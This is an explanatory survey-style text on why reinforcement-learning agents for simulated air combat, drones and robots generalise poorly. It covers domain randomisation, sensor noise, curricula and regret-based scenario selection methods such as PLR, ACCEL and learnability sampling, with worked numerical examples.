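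Even a change of computer could affect the agent. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about 0.000001 on different graphics processors. They thought the processors probably rounded numbers differently. The agent acted fifty times a second, and the differences could grow enough to reverse the result of a fight. They therefore trained all the networks with inputs cut to six decimal places and actions cut to two.

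This shows how sensitive a single fight is, but it isn't a generalisation gap, because the altered fights could turn out better or worse and leave the average unchanged. A real aircraft differs from its simulated copy by far more than a millionth, so we shouldn't expect a real fight to follow the same course as the simulated one, and can at most hope for a similar win rate.

### Agents made for one simulator

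Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*, warned that most agents in this research were "tailored to work within their specific learning environments". They expected many to fail in even slightly different environments. Their employer, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, wants learned opponents for pilot training, and these are useful only if they work in the simulators that the pilots use.

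The later survey by Gorton and colleagues helps explain their concern. In 15 of the 24 groups of studies, researchers used at least one simulator they had built themselves, and no simulator appeared in more than three groups. Most studies varied the aircraft's starting positions or speeds, and some varied the number of aircraft. But Gorton and colleagues point out that nobody can predict every situation that will come up in pilot training, let alone train an agent on all of them.

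LEAD is a training system in which the simulator can be replaced. An agent could learn the basics in a fast, simple simulator that leaves out gravity and air pressure, then continue in a slower, more accurate one. As in BVR Sim, the agent sends general commands, here for course and speed, which resemble those that other military simulators accept. If two simulators accept the same commands, the policy at least doesn't need a new set of actions when it moves between them.

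Strand and colleagues demonstrated the system with an agent that had to fly at a given position beside a leading aircraft. In tests with random starting positions, the agent got within 250 metres of its assigned position in 7,597 of 9,000 episodes, or 84%. It also stayed in formation most of the time when the leader made several turns, although the leader had always flown straight during training.

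This is a success for a reactive agent, but the test was easier than it sounds. The agent observes the current course and speed of its assigned position, and the direction and distance to it. It had practised with leaders flying in every direction, so at any moment of a turn its observation probably resembled one from training. The turns mostly changed the order of these observations, which doesn't affect an agent without memory. The researchers judged the turns by watching and didn't measure them. About half of their training runs produced agents that had learned nothing, and the figures come from a run that worked.

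They hadn't yet trained or flown the agent in a second simulator. They displayed its flights in VR-Forces, a commercial military simulation program, but their own simulator calculated the movements. Selmonaj and colleagues later connected their three-dimensional agents to VR-Forces, but they also took all their measurements in their own simulator. Neither demonstration therefore shows how much performance an agent loses when it changes simulators.

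### A learned agent in a real F-16

After the AlphaDogfight Trials, developers in the Air Combat Evolution programme loaded an agent into the X-62A, a modified F-16 also called VISTA. According to Gorton and colleagues, the agent controlled the aircraft over several flights against various simulated adversaries and weapons.

Flying a real aircraft against a simulated enemy is a good test of whether the agent can cope with real dynamics, but a weaker test of whether it can cope with real observations, because a computer can report the simulated enemy's exact position. A real enemy has to be found and tracked, and the agent then has to act on estimates that may be late or wrong. If the weapons are also simulated, any errors in the missile model remain.

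Flying a real aircraft against simulated enemies is still a sensible step, because it changes the dynamics while leaving most of the fight as it was in training. If the agent flies badly, the cause is probably the aircraft or its sensors, not the opponent. Pope and colleagues also planned to approach real flight gradually, by adding imperfect information, varied simulator settings and other aircraft models to the training, and then flying small aircraft before full-scale ones.

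The results from BVR Sim suggest that the choice of commands will matter in moving to real flight. Lockheed's networks sent their commands straight to the F-16's flight control system, so any difference between the simulated and the real aircraft would affect them directly. If a policy instead outputs a heading, an altitude and a speed, a controller that engineers have tuned on the real aircraft can compensate for part of that difference. The F-22 results show that, depending on its quality, the controller can preserve much of a sound policy's performance or ruin it completely. But they compare one simulated aircraft with another, and a real one may differ from its model in ways that no controller setting corrects.

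An agent that can control a real aircraft may still fight worse than it did in the simulator. Measuring the gap would take many real fights, since estimating a win rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100. Sun and Tan ran 960 simulated fights for each entry in their table, but every real fight requires fuel, crew and an aircraft.

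## Does training on a mixture of scenarios close the gap?

In mixed-scenario training, the software draws each episode from a set of different scenarios. An agent trained in many slightly different scenarios is less likely to depend on the details of any one, so it may cope with a real world that matches none of them exactly. Pope and colleagues planned to train their agent this way, by varying the simulator's settings, before flying it in a real aircraft. The most common form in robotics is domain randomisation, in which the software draws simulator parameters at random from chosen ranges.

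### How the method works

The designer first decides what will vary. For robots, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists common choices such as mass, friction, motor strength and delay, sensor errors and outside disturbances. For a fighter agent, the list might include aircraft type, missile range and the enemy's tactics. The designer then sets the possible values for each factor and how likely each value is. At the start of each episode, the software draws one value for each factor and usually keeps it until the episode ends.

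The learning algorithm adjusts the policy in the usual way. Because the scenario changes between episodes, the algorithm is now looking for the policy with the highest average return over all of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}\left[J(\pi, c)\right].$$

*Physical AI* (2026) gives the same objective for domain randomisation, with the simulator parameters as the context $c$. The maximised expression is the training term of the generalisation gap. The designer hopes that $p_{\text{train}}$ is broad enough that a policy that does well on it will also do well in the test contexts.

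Averaging returns over several scenarios penalises reliance on a cue that holds in only one of them. Suppose that a fighter's enemy always starts to the north, and that flying north and flying towards the enemy both earn an average return of 0.8. If the enemy instead starts equally often in each of four directions, flying north might still earn 0.8 in a quarter of the episodes but only 0.1 in the others. Its average falls to 0.275, while flying towards the enemy still earns 0.8, so the intended behaviour now scores higher in training. This works only if the cue fails often enough, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that an agent may still learn to rely on a cue that has only a few exceptions in training.

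Training on a mixture of scenarios stops the policy from relying on a cue only if the mixture varies that cue. If the enemy starts in every direction but always at the same altitude, the policy can still rely on that altitude. A small set of scenarios may also let the network learn each one separately. With three maps that differ in ground colour, it could use the colour to choose among three memorised routes that would be useless on a fourth map. The CoinRun agents needed thousands of levels for a similar reason.

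### Noise in early simulators

Researchers were testing this idea before neural networks became the usual choice. *Simulation-Assisted Learning by Competition* (Ramsey, Grefenstette and Schultz, 1990) studied the effect of differences in noise between a training simulator and its target environment. *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles* (1992), by two of the same researchers, summarised the result, which was that learned behaviour is robust, and might work in the real world, if the simulator has more noise or more varied conditions than the real world.

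The same three researchers describe such experiments in detail in a journal article, *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition* (Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz, 1990). They trained a simulated aircraft to evade a missile that is faster but turns less tightly and loses speed as it manoeuvres. At each step, if-then rules set the aircraft's turning rate to one of nine values, based on six readings such as the missile's distance, direction and speed. The learning system kept 100 sets of rules, tested them in the simulator, and combined and altered the better ones for 200 generations.

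In one experiment, Grefenstette and colleagues compared rules trained on fixed and varied starts to the episode. In fixed starts, the missile was always 1,000 units away, travelling at a speed of 700 and aimed straight at the aircraft. In varied starts, its distance and speed differed from these values by up to 20%, and its aim by up to 72 degrees. Rules trained on fixed starts did well on them but much worse on varied ones, and their success fell steadily as the variation widened. Rules trained on varied starts did well throughout, although they took longer to learn and were slightly less effective on fixed starts. The researchers suggest that fixed starts reward timed manoeuvres, such as waiting three steps and then turning hard right, which fail when the missile arrives at a different speed.

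Another experiment added noise to the readings of the missile's distance, direction, heading and speed. The noise was large, with a standard deviation of 36 degrees for the heading. Rules trained with clean sensors did poorly with noisy ones, while rules trained with noise showed no significant loss in performance when the sensors were clean. Sensor noise changes at every step, so it isn't strictly a context, but it also makes it harder for a policy to rely on exact values.

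These experiments used simulated environments for both training and target. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) transferred controllers from simulation to a real Khepera, a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They built their simulator from measurements of the robot and used artificial evolution to develop neural networks for avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. The networks were recurrent, so they were not strictly reactive. The simulator had no noise, the amount observed on the robot, or twice that amount. They ran the evolution five times for each task and noise level, then scored each behaviour out of ten for how good it was in simulation and how closely the real robot reproduced it.

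| Task | What the researchers scored | No noise | Observed noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | quality in simulation | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Avoiding obstacles | match with the real robot | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Approaching a lamp | quality in simulation | 6.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Approaching a lamp | match with the real robot | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best average in every row. Without noise, one simulated robot circled the arena indefinitely by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, and because its network ignored the sensors on one side, it ran into things.

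Too much noise also produced a strategy that worked only in simulation. One network drove the robot towards the lamp only when sensors on both sides gave strong enough readings. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both readings were slightly too weak, but the doubled noise occasionally pushed them over the threshold and the robot moved forward. With the weaker noise of the real world, the robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed away.

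*Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* (1998) later cited the missile and Khepera research as support for the rule that too much noise is better than too little. The missile experiments support that rule, but the Khepera scores hardly do. Compared with no noise, double noise improved the match with the real robot by 0.6 points on one task and reduced it by 0.2 on the other. Neither difference means much with five runs per condition and subjective scores. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2025) reports conditions in which agents trained without noise did better in a noisy test than agents trained with it. A policy can therefore come to depend on noise, as it can on other features of the training world, and adding more noise than the target contains isn't always safe.

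### Robots that learned in simulation

The best-known early success of domain randomisation with a neural network is OpenAI's robot hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the control policies only in simulation, and the real five-fingered hand then solved a Rubik's cube. They used automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of each parameter once the policy does well enough within the current range. This greatly improved transfer from simulation to the real hand.

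The robot hand results are weaker evidence about reactive agents, because the hand's policies had memory. Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs that these policies adapted to their environment while running. A policy with memory could detect from the first few movements how slippery the cube is and adjust its grip, whereas a reactive policy may have to use the same grip for every cube.

Swift, a drone racer, relied more in its training on measurements from the real world. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*) trained its policy, a small network without memory, in a simulator. They then had a simulator-trained policy fly the real track while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's exact position. They used these recordings to measure the errors in the drone's own position estimates and the differences between its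 real and simulated movements. The errors in the position estimates looked random, while the differences in movement were largely repeatable. They added models of both to the simulator and trained the policy further.

Swift still trained with random variation, but the size and shape of that variation came from measurements instead of a guess. The measurements came from flights by a learned policy, so they were more likely to cover the situations that matter for such a policy.

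Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest race time by half a second. It lost four races by colliding with the opponent, which it couldn't detect; four by hitting a gate; and two by being slower. The policy has no memory, but its input comes from a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the drone's position and corrects it with each new measurement, so the observation already contains much of the useful information about the past.

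These races show that the reality gap was small on this track, where the researchers had taken their measurements, but they do not test the policy on a new one. Swift can also fail if the lighting changes, because its vision system relies on the track looking as it did in training. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training the vision system in more diverse conditions, which would add variety where the measurements covered too little.

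Kinds of variety are easier to compare in robot arms that work from camera images. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers varied the background, lighting, other objects on the table, table height and camera position in the simulated training scenes, then measured success on a real robot without further training. Models trained without variation did poorly. Varying the camera position and table height helped most, and varying all five features gave the best results. For some features, particularly the background and camera position, drawing new values for every image instead of once per episode raised real-world success by a further 3–8%.

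The camera and the table probably matter more because they change the relation between the image and the correct movement. If the camera moves to the left, an object at the centre of the image is in a different place, so the arm has to reach somewhere else. A change in wall colour doesn't affect the correct movement. Repainting a simulated world is easy, but in this test it was less useful than changing the geometry.

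Real data can also be part of the mixture. *Physical AI* describes research on a pushing task in which adding simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce. The gains levelled off unless the amount of real data also grew, so randomised simulation supplemented real data in this case but didn't replace them. Training on both sources together also worked better than training in simulation first and then continuing on real data.

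### More situations from the same scenarios

An agent may have seen only a small part of its training scenarios, so designers don't always need to add new ones. Weltevrede and colleagues examined this in their four-room grid world, using agents that learned from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the algorithm draws on repeatedly. All agents began by exploring with random actions and gradually took fewer of them. In the five versions of the experiment, this decline ended after 50,000 to 500,000 steps, and the buffer kept every step. Longer exploration hardly changed the training return, but it improved the return from new starting states.

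The improvement is easy to explain for starts that the agent could have reached during training. A policy that acts optimally in every reachable state also acts optimally from any of those starts. But the agents also improved in rooms with new doorways, which they couldn't have reached.

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, explain this with a smaller example. An agent has to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid. In each of four training tasks, it starts at the end of a different arm, against a different background colour. If the agent always takes the shortest route, each colour appears with only one correct action. It can then learn a rule such as "on blue, go down" and ignore its position. If it also visits the other arms, it sees every colour with all four correct actions, so colour no longer predicts what to do. In their experiment, standard PPO agents failed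 on a new background colour, while agents trained on all reachable states did not.

The Explore-Go method starts each episode with a random number of exploratory steps, chosen without regard to the reward. The agent then begins its ordinary training from wherever it ends up. A fighter agent trained this way might start some fights at low speed or with the enemy behind it. It would then practise recovering from positions that a competent policy rarely gets into by itself.

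The extra states have much the same effect as data augmentation, in which the designer makes altered copies of training observations. In the cross-shaped grid, recolouring the background would also pair each colour with every correct action. This works if the designer knows how the alteration affects the correct action. A new background colour leaves it unchanged, while a mirrored radar picture swaps left and right turns. But augmentation changes only what the agent observes, so the designer has to vary the simulator to teach the agent how a heavier aircraft responds to the controls.

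More coverage can also introduce errors. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action partly from their own estimates for later states, which are often poor for states the agent rarely visits. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* reports that adding random steps to the replay buffer improved generalisation slightly but made the value estimates less accurate. An incorrect estimate ties an observation to a false value, which can create a new misleading cue. Explore-Go avoided most of this problem because the agent trained properly from the new states, and it generalised better. The paper cautions that its results don't fully isolate this cause. Most of its tasks consist of reaching a particular state, and the method has not been tested in a fight against an active opponent.

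### The costs of variety

Training on a wide range of scenarios can make a reactive policy cautious, because it often can't observe the quantity that varies. Suppose a drone's return equals how hard it turns, but is zero if it turns harder than some limit and loses control. The real drone's limit is 1. If the training limits range evenly from 0.9 to 1.1, the best single choice is to turn at 0.9, because any harder turn fails in too many episodes. If they range evenly from 0.7 to 1.3, the best choice is 0.7. On the real drone, the narrower range therefore gives 10% less return, and the wider range 30% less, than a policy that could observe the limit and turn at 1.

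The results from a humanoid walking robot fit this pattern. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared policies trained with narrow, medium and wide ranges. The typical error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ones and 0.27 with wide ones. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly differed. Here, too little variety increased the forward-speed error more than too much did.

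*GzDRL* (2026) compared two policies in a simulated task where a quadcopter balances an upright pendulum. One policy trained with fixed parameters, and the other trained with the mass, inertia and motor response times varying by up to 10% either way. During training, the average reward was 428 for the fixed-parameter policy and 398 for the randomised one. On 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, it was 440 for the fixed-parameter policy and 643 for the randomised one. Both policies scored higher in the test than in training, so the conditions probably differed in other ways, and subtracting test scores from training scores wouldn't give a meaningful gap. But both faced the same kind of test, and the randomised policy scored far higher on it after scoring only slightly lower in training.

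Training on varied scenarios doesn't always reduce performance in the original one. Sun and Tan's policy performed better in the F-16 when it had also trained in four other aircraft.

The method offers no guarantee outside the training ranges. *Physical AI* points out that even a range that includes the real value may be of little use if training rarely uses values close to it. This happens easily when many quantities vary at once. Suppose a designer randomises ten parameters independently, and half of each range is close enough to the real value to be useful. All ten will be close enough in only $0.5^{10}$ of episodes, or about one in a thousand. Some of the other combinations may be physically impossible, such as a very heavy robot with almost no inertia, and a policy trained on them can learn to ignore differences that matter.

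Training also becomes harder. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that large variations can make learning diverge, so its method widens the ranges gradually. The theoretical guarantees are also limited. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), a known upper bound on the reality gap for uniform ranges grows in proportion to $N^3 \log N$, where $N$ is the number of candidate simulators. Going from 10 candidates to 20 makes that bound about ten times looser, though the actual gap need not grow. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) adds that the known bounds all assume a finite set of actions, while most robots receive continuous commands.

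The designer also has to guess what will vary. If they never think of wind, the training scenarios won't include it, however wide the other ranges are. Opponents are especially hard to cover, since KataGo trained against a series of attackers and still lost to slightly different ones.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends estimating the real system's parameters first, then randomising them only within the remaining uncertainty. Designers can also fit the training distribution to recorded data from the real system, so that most episodes use plausible values. Both approaches need data from the target, which a designer may not have for a new aircraft or an enemy's tactics. The same text recommends testing the policy at both the standard settings and settings kept out of training, which would reveal excessive caution and failures beyond the training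 ranges.

### Average return or worst return

Standard domain randomisation maximises average return, so a policy can make up for failures in rare or difficult scenarios with good results elsewhere. Worst-case training instead looks for the policy whose lowest return over the scenarios is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{c}\ J(\pi, c).$$

The invented returns below show how the two objectives can lead to different choices. The average assumes the three kinds of weather are equally common.

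| Policy | Calm air | Moderate wind | Strong gusts | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Balanced | 80 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Cautious | 55 | 55 | 50 | 53 | 50 |

Average-case training would choose the balanced policy, and worst-case training would choose the cautious one. The better choice depends on the weather the aircraft will meet. If calm air and moderate wind remain equally common, the cautious policy has the higher average only when strong gusts occur in more than half of all flights. But even when gusts are rare, the operator may prefer the cautious policy if a return of 30 means a damaged aircraft, or if an enemy can wait for strong gusts before attacking.

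Averages are particularly unsuitable for enforcing a safety limit. *SPiDR* (2025) proves by example that standard domain randomisation can produce an unsafe policy even when every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality. Suppose that the most rewarding action leads to a dangerous state with a probability of at most 51% in the simulators, but 52% in reality. If each later step in that state costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the expected cost is at most 4.59 in the simulators, but 4.68 in reality. A policy that takes this action therefore meets a safety limit of 4.6 throughout training but exceeds it in the real world. Training does not encourage a safety margin, because the more dangerous action earns more reward.

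A single hopeless scenario can determine the result of worst-case training. Suppose the designer adds a hurricane in which the fast policy earns 2, the balanced policy 1 and the cautious policy 0. The hurricane is now the worst case for all three, so worst-case training would choose the fast policy, which does worst in strong gusts. Comparing regret instead of return would largely avoid this, because no policy could have earned much in the hurricane. The balanced policy has the smallest maximum regret of the three, at 20 points, with or without the hurricane.

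## Does the order of the training scenarios matter?

Plain mixed-scenario training draws scenarios in random order, so an agent may face strong gusts before it can fly in calm air. A curriculum is a rule for ordering the training scenarios, usually by difficulty. Researchers claim that a curriculum makes hard tasks learnable and that it helps the finished policy generalise. The second claim means that if two agents do equally well in the training scenarios, the one trained with a curriculum should do better in new ones.

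An agent that has learned more usually scores higher in both training and testing, so evidence that a curriculum helps learning is easy to mistake for evidence that it helps generalisation. Suppose a fighter agent trained in random order wins 30% of its training fights and 25% of its test fights, while one trained with a curriculum wins 80% and 60%. The curriculum raises the test score by 35 points but widens the gap from 5 points to 20. The agent wins more test fights because it learned more, even though what it learned carries over no better.

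This comparison works only if both training scores come from the same fixed set of scenarios. An agent whose opponents keep getting harder may show a flat win rate even though it is improving.

### From small maps to large ones

An agent that learns from reward learns little from a task it never completes. If a task has five stages and an untrained agent has a 10% chance of passing each, it completes the whole task about once in 100,000 episodes. If it starts just before the last stage, it succeeds in one episode in ten. Once it has mastered that stage, the designer can start it one stage earlier.

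In *Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Theile, Zapata Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) used a curriculum to train a simulated drone to photograph certain areas of a map without entering no-fly zones. The drone earns a reward only when it has covered all of these areas, which they consider nearly impossible to do by chance on a large map. Training therefore began on maps a tenth of the full size, and the software adjusted the map size according to the drone's results.

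The difficulty $d$ is the map's area as a share of the full area. The software keeps a running average $p$, to which each completed map contributes its difficulty and each failure contributes 0. It sets the next difficulty to $p/0.8$, within the limits of 0.1 and 1, so the maps grow only while the agent completes more than 80% of them. For example, at a difficulty of 0.5, an agent that completes 90% of its maps moves $p$ towards 0.45 and the difficulty towards 0.56, while one that completes 70% moves the difficulty towards 0.44.

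Theile and colleagues trained three agents, which took about 600,000 steps to get beyond the smallest maps and about 10 million to reach full-sized ones. One agent suddenly got worse after about 2.5 million steps, and the rule gave it smaller maps again. The trained agents could complete new random maps and two maps designed by hand. But every agent had the curriculum, so the study doesn't show how well an agent would do without it. It also doesn't show that the curriculum helped on the hand-designed maps. Theile and colleagues attribute the agents' success on those maps to how challenging the random maps were.

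Air combat researchers use curricula in the same way. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation*, Jung, Son and colleagues (2026) first placed a simulated F-16 behind its opponent in a fight without weapons, then gradually moved to neutral starting positions and added missiles and defences. They did this to make training faster and more stable. All the learning methods they compared used the same curriculum, and the opponents stayed fixed in training and testing, so the results don't measure the effect of the order.

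### Forgetting and old habits

An agent can forget how to handle easy scenarios if the curriculum stops including them. A neural network uses the same weights in every scenario, so an update that improves its play against armed enemies can worsen its play against unarmed ones. If the unarmed enemies never return, the agent receives no rewards that would correct this. A simple remedy is to keep some easy scenarios throughout training.

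Designers can check for forgetting by testing the finished policy at every earlier stage. The drone agents passed such a test, still doing best on small maps after about 40 million further steps, mostly on full-sized ones. But completing a large map requires most of the skills needed for a small one, so those agents were less likely to forget than a fighter that meets a different kind of enemy at each stage.

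An agent can also learn an easy scenario so thoroughly that a harder one becomes more difficult to learn. Suppose a fighter first trains against unarmed enemies and learns to fly straight at them. Against armed enemies it needs to turn away for five decisions in a row, but its policy now turns away only 1% of the time. It would complete the whole manoeuvre by chance about once in ten billion attempts, whereas an untrained policy that turns away half the time would complete it once in 32.

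Old habits may have slowed the experienced F-16 pairs' learning against the lead-trail tactic, although Toubman's thesis reported no such delay. A designer can reduce this risk by choosing easy scenarios that reward the same actions as the hard ones. For example, an enemy that is armed but slow to fire would be a better first opponent than an unarmed one.

### A teacher that looks for regret

Hand-made curricula depend on the designer's idea of what is difficult. An automatic curriculum leaves the choice to a program, which researchers call the teacher. Many teachers choose by regret, and training then follows a cycle:

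1. The teacher proposes a batch of scenarios, either at random or by altering earlier ones.
2. The agent plays a few episodes in each, and the teacher records its returns.
3. The teacher estimates the best achievable return in each scenario and subtracts the agent's to get the regret.
4. The agent trains mostly in the scenarios with the highest regret.
5. The teacher measures again, since the training has changed the agent's returns.

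Consider a fighter agent with three possible scenarios.

| Scenario | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone patrol | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Evading enemy | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Ambush | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A teacher that selects scenarios by regret chooses the evading enemy, where the agent could gain 40 points, whereas one that selects by low score chooses the ambush, where the agent's score is already the best possible.

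Suppose practice raises the agent's return against the evading enemy to 55 but lowers its return against the lone patrol to 70. The regrets are now 5 and 30, so the teacher sends the agent back to the lone patrol. Choosing scenarios by regret can therefore counteract forgetting, as long as the teacher keeps measuring old scenarios.

If the teacher always finds the scenario with the highest regret, the agent has to make its largest regret as small as possible. Researchers call this objective minimax regret:

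$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{c}\ \left[J^*(c) - J(\pi, c)\right],$$

where $J^*(c)$ is the best return achievable in context $c$. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, explain why the objective is attractive. If the teacher and the agent reach an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the agent can solve every solvable scenario. This holds only under certain conditions on the reward, including that no failure earns more than a success.

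The guarantee doesn't ensure that training reaches an equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that several widely used methods have no proof that they converge. A reactive agent can also have regret that training can't remove, because it can't reliably solve both of two scenarios that look identical but require different actions. The teacher may then keep returning to these scenarios while the agent learns nothing new.

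### PAIRED, prioritised level replay and ACCEL

*TRACED* (2025) points out that a teacher rarely knows the best achievable return, because finding it would take an optimal policy for every scenario. The well-known automatic curricula differ mainly in how they estimate this return and where they get their scenarios, which researchers in this field usually call levels.

PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a second agent alongside the first. A teacher network designs a level, both agents play it, and the teacher's reward is the second agent's return minus the first's. The teacher gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail. If the second agent earns 50 against the evading enemy and the first earns 20, PAIRED estimates a regret of 30, although the true regret is 40. If both earn 20, the estimate is zero, so the teacher gets no reward for a useful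 level.

Prioritised level replay (PLR), from 2021, generates levels at random, scores them after the agent has played them, and stores the ones with high scores. It then trains the agent on stored levels, favouring those with high scores and those it hasn't used for a while. This requires neither a second agent nor a teacher that learns. A later version trains the agent only on stored levels and uses the random ones just for scoring.

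PLR commonly uses one of two scores, both based on the critic's predictions of future reward. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level minus the critic's average prediction over the episode. Positive value loss (PVL) is the average amount by which outcomes exceeded the critic's predictions during the episode, with shortfalls counted as zero.

ACCEL, from 2022, extends PLR by making small random changes to stored levels. It takes a level with a high score, changes it, perhaps by adding a few walls, and keeps the new version if that also scores well. Levels can become complicated over many such changes, with each version only a little harder than the last.

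The results on new levels favour storing good levels over designing them with a network. In mazes, Mead and colleagues found that a learned teacher that designed the whole level in advance, as PAIRED's does, did substantially worse than every other method they tested, including random levels. They think this was largely because its levels lacked variety. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested agents on 1,000 new random mazes. PLR agents solved 97.7% and ACCEL agents 97.6%, compared with 95.0% for agents trained on random mazes. The improvement is small in absolute terms, but it halves the failure rate, approximately. All the agents had recurrent networks, so they were not strictly reactive.

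### Do the scores measure regret?

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, questioned whether MaxMC and PVL measure regret. They built a simulator in which a wheeled robot uses laser distance measurements to reach a goal among obstacles. They then tested an agent trained with PLR on 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC tended to be slightly higher on levels the agent solved more often, where a measure of regret should be lower. PVL was so noisy that it was also high on levels the agent had mastered.

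They suspect the critic is the cause, because it can't predict returns well when the robot sees so little of the map. For example, suppose the fighter agent has once earned 100 against the lone patrol, but the critic predicts only 70. MaxMC gives that scenario a score of 30. Against the evading enemy, the agent's best attempt is 35 and the critic correctly predicts 20, so the score is 15. The teacher therefore picks the lone patrol, where the agent can gain 5 points, over the evading enemy, where it can gain 40.

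Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing levels by "learnability" instead. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is

$$p(1-p).$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a success to learn from, and $1-p$ is the room for improvement. Their product is highest, at 0.25, when the agent solves the level half the time, and zero when it always or never solves it. Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), tests the agent on thousands of random levels and stores the most learnable ones for training. The table shows averages over training for the levels each method stored.

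| Levels | Average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| Stored by PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| Stored by ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| All random levels that SFL tested | 69% | 0.01 |
| Stored by SFL | 59% | 0.22 |

So PLR and ACCEL agents had already mastered most of their stored levels. Practice on those levels may partly explain this. But a good measure of regret should then have fallen for those levels, and the software should have replaced them. Even the 50 levels with the highest scores had low learnability.

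Rutherford and colleagues tested the finished agents on 10,000 random solvable levels. They then reran each agent on its worst levels, so that one unlucky attempt wouldn't count against it. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success, but SFL did better than PLR, ACCEL and plain randomisation on the worst levels. With four robots, PLR and ACCEL did no better than plain randomisation, and SFL beat all three.

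The failure with four robots is weaker evidence against PLR and ACCEL than it looks. Rutherford and colleagues chose the learning algorithm's settings to suit plain randomisation and reused them for every method. They also tuned each method's own settings with one robot and didn't retune them for four. SFL did well under the same conditions, though, so the settings can't have prevented every curriculum from working. Liu and Chen's results show that PLR and ACCEL can beat randomisation in mazes.

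Rutherford and colleagues don't reject regret itself. In the single-robot task, they could compute something close to it by using only solvable levels and scoring each by the share of attempts the agent failed. An agent trained with this score did about as well as one trained with SFL. When they allowed unsolvable levels, the score worked badly, because the agent always fails those levels, which gives them the highest score.

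### Replies to the critique

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability to select levels, citing how poorly the older scores match it. The original measure works only where the agent either wins or loses. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* extends it to other tasks by looking for levels where the agent's return varies a lot between attempts and is close to its average over all levels. With this change, SFL did better in the game Craftax.

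Mead and colleagues instead tried to improve the estimate of regret. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), is higher when an episode goes worse than it could have. Suppose an agent reaches a point from which its critic predicts a return of 80, but the agent gets only 10. If 80 was achievable, as the critic's estimate suggests, the regret from that point is about 70. The critic may overestimate the return on impossible levels, so any level the agent has never solved scores zero.

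They tested the scores in mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes of this kind the agent can ignore both, because another route leads to the goal. Only a few mazes require the key, and these are the hardest. On them, PLR did extremely poorly with either of the older scores and SFL also did poorly, but PLR with MNA did better than any other existing method.

The formula for learnability may explain this. A maze that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, while one it solves once in twenty attempts scores only 0.05. A teacher that ranks levels by learnability will therefore choose ordinary mazes of medium difficulty over mazes whose door the agent has only just begun to open. This is an inference from the formula, but it fits the view of Mead and colleagues that the final result of an episode carries too little information in such mazes.

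Larger mazes caused a different problem because PLR and ACCEL rely on random generation or random changes, which seldom produce a large maze that requires the key. Mead and colleagues therefore trained a teacher network that builds the maze piece by piece as the agent explores it. This teacher did best in the key mazes, and its advantage grew as the mazes got larger, but training took about four times as long.

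### A thousand unseen terrains

Liu and Chen's own method, PATH, combines a hand-made order with an automatic choice. The designer specifies how to make any scenario slightly harder, for example by adding blocks to a maze. The software follows many paths at once, each from an easy scenario to harder ones. It moves to the next scenario on a path when the agent's average return reaches a set threshold, and abandons the path after too many unsuccessful tries.

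At first, PATH chooses paths at random. Once enough paths have ended, it selects the scenarios with the highest PVL and follows several paths from each one the agent masters. It also keeps starting new paths from the easiest scenarios, which the agent passes through quickly if it still remembers them and practises more if it has forgotten them.

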